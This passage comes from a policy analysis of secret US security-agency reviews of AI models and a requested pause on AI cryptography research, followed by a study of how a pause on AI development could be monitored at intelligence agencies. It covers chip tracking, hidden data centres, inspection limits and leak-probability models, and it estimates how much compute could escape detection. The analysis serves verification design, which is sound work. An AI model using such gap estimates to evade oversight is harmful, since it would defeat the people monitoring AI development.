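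The wording of the order also does not rule this out. Under the licensing clause, this section of the order does not authorise a mandatory scheme, but the clause does not forbid the government to restrict a model under some other power or mention persuasion. Government lawyers could therefore defend everything VandeHei describes. But most people who read the order would conclude that a company did not need the government's permission to release a model, and they cannot consult the classified framework, which could correct that impression.

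This account depends on one article. If VandeHei is right, the reviews depart from a declared policy through the way it was interpreted, probably with political leaders' approval. He attributes the rejections to "the administration", and he thinks the NSA's hidden work was almost certainly one reason Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a task force on superintelligence. Nothing he reports suggests that the NSA acted without the president's knowledge. The companies under review knew what was happening to their own models, unlike the surveillance court in the years when the NSA misdescribed its searches. The public did not know, and it is unclear how much Congress knew.

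### The request about cryptography

The same article is one of several reports of another intervention, for which the evidence is better. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic had raised but not resolved the question in July of how researchers, companies and governments should respond if a model found a flaw in cryptography that protects critical infrastructure. Such a case had arisen by then or arose soon afterwards.

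On 2 December the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some cryptographic systems in use. It told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. In a calmer second statement, the NSA and two other federal cyber offices judged that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* quotes both statements, along with one from eight technology companies supporting the government's advice.

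Newspapers reported a request to stop research, but neither agency statement, as quoted in the press, mentions one. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* summarises a Financial Times report of a narrower request, under which the companies would do such work only through tightly defined teams that coordinated closely with the agency. VandeHei wrote that "the Trump administration" had asked the laboratories to pause, and that it was unclear whether all of them did.

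OpenAI and Anthropic responded on 5 December in a joint statement published by OpenAI. They confirmed that while testing unreleased models they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government on "what to disclose and when". The companies did not mention a request to pause, but they argued against pausing, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

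*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times, says this appeared to confirm that the companies were continuing their tests. The NSA did not immediately answer AFP's questions. The companies also wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. This is close to what the Financial Times says the NSA wanted, so the companies may have accepted part of the request and objected to the rest, though their statement is also compatible with a refusal.

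The evidence for a serious discovery no longer depends on anonymous sources. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said on the record that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reported that an American official said it was different from a theoretical result Anthropic had published earlier in the week. The extent of the discovery is less certain. VandeHei writes that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power, a more alarming claim than any the companies have made themselves.

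The evidence for the request to pause still comes from unnamed sources, although three news organisations reported it and the companies did not deny it when they had an obvious chance to. The request does not appear to have broken any rule. The June order concerns the testing and release of models, and a federal agency may ask a company to be careful. The NSA made a similar appeal in the early 1980s, when it asked academics to submit cryptography papers voluntarily before publication. Officials who promised not to burden AI developers were privately asking them to halt a line of research, so the promise now looks incomplete, but the request was not a breach. The White House publicly endorsed the companies' statement and issued one from Clayton praising their cooperation, so political leaders evidently did not regard the NSA's contacts with them as unauthorised.

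### Whether the secrecy was justified

The discussions had been going on since the summer, according to VandeHei, and remained secret for months. There is a strong case for keeping the weakness itself secret. Knowing that a problem has a solution, and roughly where, gives a mathematician a large advantage. Other countries also have capable models that can search for the weakness, and every public detail would narrow their search. The world cannot replace its encryption in a week. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later, so a method that leaked early could expose years of stored traffic that no upgrade would protect.

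Intelligence officials also feared that China would steal the work from the laboratories, which mostly oversee their own security. That was a reason to limit both who did the research and who heard about it. VandeHei called the arrangement secret regulation but thought it was "smart, proactive thinking".

But people cannot protect themselves from a weakness they have not heard of. OpenAI and Anthropic have moved the deadline for upgrading their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. The American and British target for everyone else is the start of 2031. The companies that have seen the findings are therefore at least three and a half years ahead of the official timetable, and a hospital or bank that began planning in August without a briefing had no reason to move as fast. Some firms were briefed, including the internet company Cloudflare, whose head, Matthew Prince,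 wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal."

The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones. A weakness in common encryption helps it intercept communications for as long as the weakness stays secret. No report suggests that the agency exploited this one, and VandeHei writes that it issued its warning sooner than the companies expected. But after the random-number generator episode, outsiders will want more than the NSA's word that a delay was for their protection. The advice to adopt the new standards is easier to trust because NIST chose them through another open competition, and the companies have said that the weaknesses do not affect the new standards.

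The reasons for hiding the weakness don't explain why the government would hide its reviews of models. It could announce that the NSA had examined a dozen models and delayed three without revealing any of the mathematics to China. It could publish the rule for when a delay is compulsory, or state that delays are never compulsory, and still classify the tests so that developers could not train a model to pass them. Some secrecy about individual cases would be reasonable, since announcing that a model had failed a hacking test would make it a target for thieves. But a company that thinks the NSA has treated it unfairly now has no published standard to cite, and its competitors and customers cannot tell a safety problem from a political quarrel. Congress has assumed, in debating whether to regulate frontier AI, that the executive branch tests models with their developers' consent.

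### Secretly trained models

The reports about Mythos, the model reviews and the cryptography request describe agencies trying to get models from companies. They contain no evidence that a security agency has secretly trained a frontier model, whether or not that would have broken a civilian rule. Kosiba would hardly need to negotiate for access to every developer's systems if the NSA had an equally capable model of its own. Under the June memorandum, security agencies are also to avoid depending too heavily on any single supplier, which suggests that they expect to keep buying models.

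In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models* described intelligence agencies running commercial models, usually adapted by their developers, on secure servers cut off from the internet. Claude Gov, for example, is a version of Anthropic's model that is less likely to refuse classified documents. Many agencies wanted to build their own software around the companies' models, which often left them far behind what the public could use. The article also mentions that newer models that can act on a user's behalf were "being built inside the agencies", but does not say that anyone was training them from scratch.

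This is moderately good evidence about what agencies could do in 2025 but weaker evidence about late 2026, because the NSA has money, mathematicians and long experience with earlier kinds of AI. A secret programme would also not appear in such reports until somebody disclosed it. The most practical way to run one would be under a classified contract with a company that already trains frontier models, and an outside observer would have trouble telling that work from the company's ordinary business.

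It is also unclear what rule such a programme would break. In December 2026 no American statute limited the training of frontier models, though bills were pending in Congress. The June order covers private developers who choose to take part, and the European and British exemptions would protect most of what an intelligence service there might build for itself. An agency that secretly trained a frontier model might mislead its legislature about money or break privacy law through the data it used, but it would not violate a limit on AI development.

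## Monitoring security agencies under a pause on AI development

A pause on AI development could come from a national law or an agreement between states. Detailed proposals mostly set the limit in terms of compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run AI models. Analysts often measure compute in H100 equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one such pause for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition that would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took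 about 4 × 10^24, so the ban would cover models well behind today's best. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s in one place would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to reach the prohibited size. The coalition would also ban research that makes AI more capable.

### Who the proposals of late 2026 would bind

No government has agreed to pause AI development. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he outlined a law for frontier laboratories. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

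Three major bills were before Congress or in draft by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Of the three, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to a pause because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would halt advanced AI development, as Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

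Amodei's plan and the three bills are mainly rules for companies, with the government as regulator. The final text's definition of a developer, and any exemption for national security, would determine whether such a law covered a model that the NSA trained itself or one that a contractor trained for it under a classified contract. European legislators exempted their security agencies from the AI Act. A regulator in the Commerce Department would also need explicit power to enter an NSA building.

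So far, legislators have focused on companies. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) describes an effort to add containment rules to one of the three bills after an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face. An earlier draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have required the largest developers to undergo two outside audits a year (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

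Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and some have proposed a special committee on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against such a committee in the House to protect their own jurisdictions. The dispute matters for secret programmes because a commerce committee may have no right to see what the intelligence committee sees.

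Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) noted that no written statement from the talks included this promise. Even if both governments keep it, it restricts how their armed forces use AI but doesn't limit what they may build.

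A treaty would cover security agencies unless negotiators exempted them, whereas a domestic statute about "developers" might leave them out unintentionally.

### Counting chips and finding buildings

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides verification into two tasks. Monitors must check that known data centres do only what their owners declare, and that nobody has undeclared data centres or large hidden collections of chips. Security agencies complicate both tasks because they own buildings that outsiders cannot enter and some that outsiders do not know about.

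Monitoring would start in chip factories. A post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggests that inspectors could install cameras there and count components at each stage of production. Few companies would need monitoring, because Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines needed to print them.

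Inspecting chip factories is the most promising way to monitor a security agency, because the agency does not control access to them. Governments and companies would admit the inspectors, and an American or European agency that wanted thousands of AI chips would have to get them from one of those factories. But the inspectors would also need to know where the chips went, so the rules would have to cover military deliveries. An agreement that let a defence ministry take chips without listing them would lose most of the benefit of inspections.

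China could be harder to monitor because it has begun making its own AI chips. Tracking can also fail after chips leave the factory, as existing export controls show. Lau and colleagues mention allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer, helped supply China with restricted chips.

Large data centres are visible from outside. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how the research group Epoch AI maps them from satellite images, building permits and other local records. Governments can do the same with national technical means, without needing permission. With servers and cooling, 500,000 H100s would draw very roughly 700 megawatts, the output of a medium-sized power station. 10,000 H100s would need about 14 megawatts and be far less conspicuous.

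Satellite images of a military base can show that a building exists and gives off heat, but not whether its chips are training a language model or forecasting the weather. American and British analysts had the same difficulty working out what Soviet germ laboratories were doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of relying on detecting secret data centres, partly because one training run can be split across several sites.

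### Checking what the chips are doing

Once monitors know where the chips are, they have to check how the owner uses them. Baker and colleagues describe three technical methods:

- Security features inside the chips could keep a record of their work.
- Devices on the cables between chips could copy the traffic for comparison with what the owner declared.
- Sensors such as power meters could measure how hard the chips were working, and monitors could rerun part of a declared job to see whether the results matched.

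Monitors would add up the chip-hours used by verified work and check that too few were left over for a forbidden training run. To protect the owner's secrets, they would run the checks on a small computer cluster that both sides had inspected and trusted.

All of this could in principle work at a classified site, but the agency running the site, or a political leader above it, would have to let outsiders install and maintain the equipment. The agency would also have to declare what it was computing, in enough detail for someone to check. An agency breaking codes or simulating nuclear weapons would object to these demands more strongly than a company selling a chatbot would.

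Limiting the connections between chips would reveal less. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, say, 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group can run an existing model and send out its answers but cannot efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to confirm the wiring but would not have to see any code. This seems the best technical method for a military site that needs to run AI models but not train them.

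Most of the monitoring methods that best protect secrets are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get round the methods that rely on chips and attached devices until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors can often make up for missing technology by visiting in person. Visits are a reasonable substitute at a commercial data centre, but they are the kind of access a security agency would find hardest to grant. Monitoring would therefore be weakest at classified sites if a pause began soon.

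### Auditors and staff

Counting chips would not stop all forbidden research. The institute's post cites early work that examined recent advances in AI methods and found that researchers had developed about two-thirds of them with less computing power than 16 H100s provide. The post therefore proposes placing auditors permanently inside organisations that used to do AI research. If OpenAI switched to selling products based on existing models, for example, American and Chinese auditors could stay there to confirm that it had stopped developing new ones. American nuclear power plants already have two resident government inspectors each.

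A company could probably accept foreign auditors, but the NSA would not let a Chinese official into its research offices, and China's agencies would refuse an American. Auditors with security clearances from the agency's own country are more realistic. The agency's director or the president would grant their access, and either might withdraw it when it became inconvenient.

The post also suggests watching the few hundred people whose work matters most, and its author guessed that stopping the top 500 would slow progress in AI methods to about a third of its current rate. That guess assumed humans were still doing the research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. A secret project with a good enough model would need fewer of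 the people being watched.

Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews are relatively simple and could provide some assurance with little preparation. How well these methods work depends on how many people know of a breach and how loyal those people are. Classified sites would not have to admit inspectors, because the witnesses already work there. But the witnesses need legal permission to speak, and agencies choose staff partly for their ability to keep secrets. Interviews with senior officials would be less useful, because compartmentation may have kept them from learning of a breach.

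### How much compute could stay hidden

The institute's author guessed that computing power equivalent to between 10,000 and 500,000 H100 chips would escape monitoring, but conceded that "Nobody knows." The number should fall as hidden chips wear out. At half their rated speed, 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^24 operations in a little over two days, and 500,000 could do it in just over an hour. A run a hundred times larger would take 10,000 chips nearly eight months and 500,000 chips less than five days. These times assume that all the chips work together efficiently, which is difficult across several sites, but the upper end of the guess would still be a serious gap in a pause. The author thinks the real number is likely to be low enough not to be a major concern.

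In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a recommended course for AI in which the United States and China jointly control the supply of AI chips, audit each other's data centres and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group estimated, with 80 per cent confidence, that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of the diversion. If the world's compute at that point equalled 200 million H100 chips, the hidden share would equal between 200,000 and 2.8 million.

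In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25 per cent of the world's roughly 200 million. About half of the world's chips are working on AI research and development, so open researchers have about 200 times as much compute as the covert project. If progress depended on compute alone, the covert project would need 200 days to do what open researchers did in one.

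Research would not slow down by exactly that factor. Covert researchers could copy better methods from open laboratories, which is one reason the plan restricts new methods more tightly than it restricts chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says that even with 1.5 per cent of the world's compute, a covert project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. That conclusion depends heavily on compute remaining the main constraint. If someone found a much more efficient way to train AI, a few hundred thousand hidden chips could be enough.

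Both estimates are about a state that cheats, not an agency that deceives its own government. A state can order its chipmakers, power companies and customs officers to help. An agency acting alone would have to hide its purchases from the treasury and its building from other ministries, so its programme would probably be much smaller. Its one advantage over a cheating state would be that the diplomats and ministers assuring other governments that the country was keeping the pause would sincerely believe it.

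### How long staff might keep the secret

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a simple model of how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to test claims such as that NASA had faked the moon landings, but the same formula can be applied to a covert AI programme. If *N* people know a secret and each has a chance *p* of exposing it in any year, the probability that it comes out within *t* years is

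*L* = 1 − e^(−*t* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*])

The expression (1 − *p*)^*N* is the chance that nobody talks in a given year. Subtracting it from one gives the chance that somebody does, and the rest of the formula extends that risk over *t* years.

Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals. For the NSA's PRISM programme, which collected data from internet companies, he assumed that 30,000 people had kept the secret for six years and that the chance of exposure had reached one half by then. That gives *p* = 4.09 × 10^−6, or about four leaks a year for every million people. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, gives almost the same rate. A scandal over bad forensic science at the FBI gives a rate 60 times higher, based on 500 people keeping the secret for six years. All three rates follow from his assumptions.

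At the lowest rate, a programme of 500 people has about a 0.2 per cent chance of exposure each year, and one of 30,000 people has about an 11.5 per cent chance.

| Programme | Chance of exposure, lowest rate | Chance of exposure, highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 people for 5 years | 1.0% | 44% |
| 30,000 people for 15 years | 82% | Over 99.9% |

The formula has a small flaw, since it treats a yearly probability as a continuous rate. The more usual form, 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*), raises the 82 per cent to 84 and leaves the 1.0 per cent unchanged. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, pointed out a more serious error in the versions for groups that shrink over time, where the probability that a secret has already come out can fall. Grimes accepted the point. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*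 (Grimes, 2021) used a more general equation that gives the same formula for a group of fixed size.

The leak rate is a bigger problem than the formula. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only secrets that had come out, and nobody can count those that have not. Grimes conceded that this might make his rate too high, but thought his other cautious assumptions more than made up for it. One of them was to count all NSA employees as if they knew about PRISM, which Hagen also criticises because far fewer people could have exposed the programme. Leaving out successful secrets makes *p* too high, while counting people who knew nothing makes it too low, and there is no way to tell from three very different cases which error is larger.

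Compartmentation also makes it hard to choose how many people to count in the estimate. If only 30 people knew that a covert AI programme broke the pause, as with the weapons work at the Soviet institute Vector, the lowest leak rate would give a 0.06 per cent chance of exposure over five years.

Hagen also reports the philosopher M Dentith's argument that the people who exposed Grimes's three scandals were not conspirators. Hagen replies that they did at least work for the institutions involved. This suggests that a reporting scheme under a pause should be open to people who maintain the cooling, order the parts or work nearby, as well as to the project's own staff.

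The model is too uncertain to predict when a particular programme would be exposed, but it gives a reason not to rely on leaks alone. A covert project could train a dangerous AI system within months, and at the lowest rate even the 30,000-person programme has only about an 11 per cent chance of exposure in its first year.

### Intelligence agencies as monitors

Scher and colleagues propose that the coalition's intelligence agencies and police find existing chips, using evidence such as informants, supply records and power data. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence as one of their six layers of verification. No other part of a government has comparable satellites, interception equipment and agents abroad. But intelligence agencies are also among the bodies most likely to run a secret AI programme. The NSA, for example, could be monitoring China for breaches while secretly breaching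 the agreement itself.

Mutual monitoring by intelligence agencies works fairly well between rivals because each side has strong reason to expose the other's secret projects. Chinese intelligence and the NSA, for example, don't need each other's permission to look for them. A president whose own agency was hiding a programme might therefore learn of it first from a foreign government, as Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze reportedly learned about his country's biological weapons programme.

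That protection fails if both sides prefer to cheat. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement worried that if the two governments watched each other's laboratories closely, both would know about any very efficient new method, and each could use it in secret. Other countries would struggle to object, because most of their evidence would come from the same two governments. Baker and colleagues list as one disadvantage of intelligence that it is difficult for outsiders to check.

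Agencies can also distort the evidence. An agency that wants its own AI programme has a motive to exaggerate what a rival is doing, as Soviet military intelligence did. Agencies may also withhold real evidence to protect a source.

Checking the monitoring devices creates another conflict. Each sensor or chip has to be examined for hidden weaknesses, and in the United States the NSA has the most expertise in finding them. After the random-number generator episode, other countries would not trust its word that a device was secure. Baker and colleagues want all sides to examine the equipment, and they list independent designs for secure chips among the unsolved research problems. A domestic regulator could not rely on the NSA's word either, so it would need its own engineers.

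Proposals for a government-run AI project could combine these roles in one organisation. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a division to track other countries' progress and a separate project to develop verification technology, both inside the organisation building the AI. However, it also proposes separating the people who monitor risks from those who manage them. Under a pause, that separation should go further, so that nobody who builds or uses an agency's AI systems also certifies that the agency has kept to the limit.

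### Possible remedies

Domestic checks are most useful when an agency breaches the agreement without authorisation, because political leaders want to know about the breach and can order the agency to admit inspectors. If the leaders approved the breach, they can block domestic inspectors, and only a foreign government, an international body or a whistleblower is likely to expose it.

The simplest remedy would be to make the head of every security agency sign an annual declaration. Directors would then have to ask their staff what the agency was doing, and would find it harder to plead ignorance later. But a statement that "the agency complies with the pause" would be nearly useless, because it could rest on a private interpretation of the rules, like the NSA's reading of "archived" data. A useful declaration would give the number and location of the agency's AI chips and the size of its largest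 training run, including work by contractors. The director should also have to attach any legal opinion that narrows the rules.

Inspectors with security clearances could then check those numbers, much as outside experts review Canada's far smaller biodefence programme. The inspectors would need a legal right of entry and clearances that neither the agency nor the president could refuse arbitrarily, since a refusal of clearances ended the Justice Department's surveillance inquiry in 2006. Inspectors who answered to Congress or the courts would be better protected, although a determined president could still obstruct them.

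Auditors are more likely to detect a covert AI programme from its spending than a covert germ programme, because the Pentagon's germ plant in Nevada cost too little to stand out in a defence budget. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 10,000 H100s would cost about $310 million and 500,000 would cost about $16 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. An auditor with access to secret accounts should notice $16 billion. But $310 million is only a little more than the NSA spent each year on its project to influence commercial encryption, so an auditor who saw only headings and totals could miss it. Auditors would need to compare what agencies paid with what the chip factories delivered. They would also have to examine contractors, since an agency might rent compute instead of buying it.

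States have let foreigners into secret military sites before. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's nuclear missile bases from 2011 until the pandemic stopped the visits in 2020. They counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid the design. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 allows "managed access", under which the host may cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a few rooms chosen at random. An inspector at a military data centre could similarly count the racks and check the wiring between them without seeing any screens.

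These precedents have limits. Warheads sit on missiles whose locations both sides know, and New START did not let inspectors search the rest of the country. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a party to demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but no government did so in the convention's first 25 years. A pause would need routine visits, or at least random ones, so that asking to see a building would not amount to an accusation.

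Staff also need a safe way to report a breach. In the United States, an employee who gives classified information to a foreign organisation risks prison, so the law enacting a pause would have to create an exception. Baker and colleagues suggest narrow, non-public reporting. An employee might be allowed to disclose that a site exists, roughly how many chips it has and that it is training a prohibited model, but not how the model works or what the agency uses it for. The employee could go first to cleared domestic inspectors, and then to the international body if the inspectors did nothing within a fixed time.

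Such a route would make exposure more likely, though perhaps not likely enough. If it raised Grimes's lowest leak rate tenfold, the chance of exposing the 500-person programme within five years would rise from 1 per cent to a little under 10 per cent. The international body would also need the right to inspect after receiving a report. Hagen points out that people who reveal secrets are often not believed, and a government could easily dismiss a single anonymous message from an intelligence officer as a foreign deception. Monitors would have good reason to be suspicious too, since the United States deceived Moscow about germ weapons.

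### Secrets that inspectors might learn

Security agencies would object, with some reason, that this access exposes secrets unrelated to any breach. An inspector who knew how many chips the NSA used for codebreaking could estimate which codes it could break. The location of a data centre that supports nuclear forces would interest an enemy planning an attack. Inspectors may also be spies. American newspapers reported in January 1999 that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. A channel for whistleblowers could attract people who wanted to harm their country or settle a quarrel with a manager.

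Supporters of verification reply that inspectors need to learn very little. They would learn much less about an agency's work from the number of chips and the size of the largest training run than from its code or data. In time, computers trusted by both sides could check the rest and show each side only whether the site had kept the rule. This may be a good solution in the 2030s, but no current version of the equipment would withstand a determined intelligence agency.

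The institute's author gives a more political answer, that leaders who believed superintelligence could kill everyone would accept intrusive inspections and threaten any country that refused them. The author calls this "verification at gunpoint". This may be right about presidents, but it treats each state as one person with one set of beliefs, a view of government that Allison criticised. A president can be convinced of the danger while the head of a laboratory thinks the rival is cheating and that the country will need its own model. In Russia, for example, the defence ministry's laboratories stayed closed despite Yeltsin's decree on germ weapons.

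A simpler solution is to keep large collections of AI chips out of places that inspectors cannot enter. Agencies could keep any number of secret buildings, provided that none held more than the permitted number of chips, and put larger clusters in separate facilities designed for inspection. They would then choose which secrets to remove before inspectors arrived. This would be more expensive and somewhat less convenient for the agencies, and inspectors would still need a way to check that the closed buildings were below the limit. Random visits under managed access, together with delivery records from chip factories, could provide moderately good evidence of that.

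Some governments would still refuse to open particular sites. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state will not cooperate, and suggest that a treaty on AI could make refusal itself a breach. Other governments would then not have to prove what was happening inside a site they could not enter. This rule would also penalise a state with legitimate secrets, so negotiators would have to agree in advance how much an agency may conceal and how long it may delay a visit.
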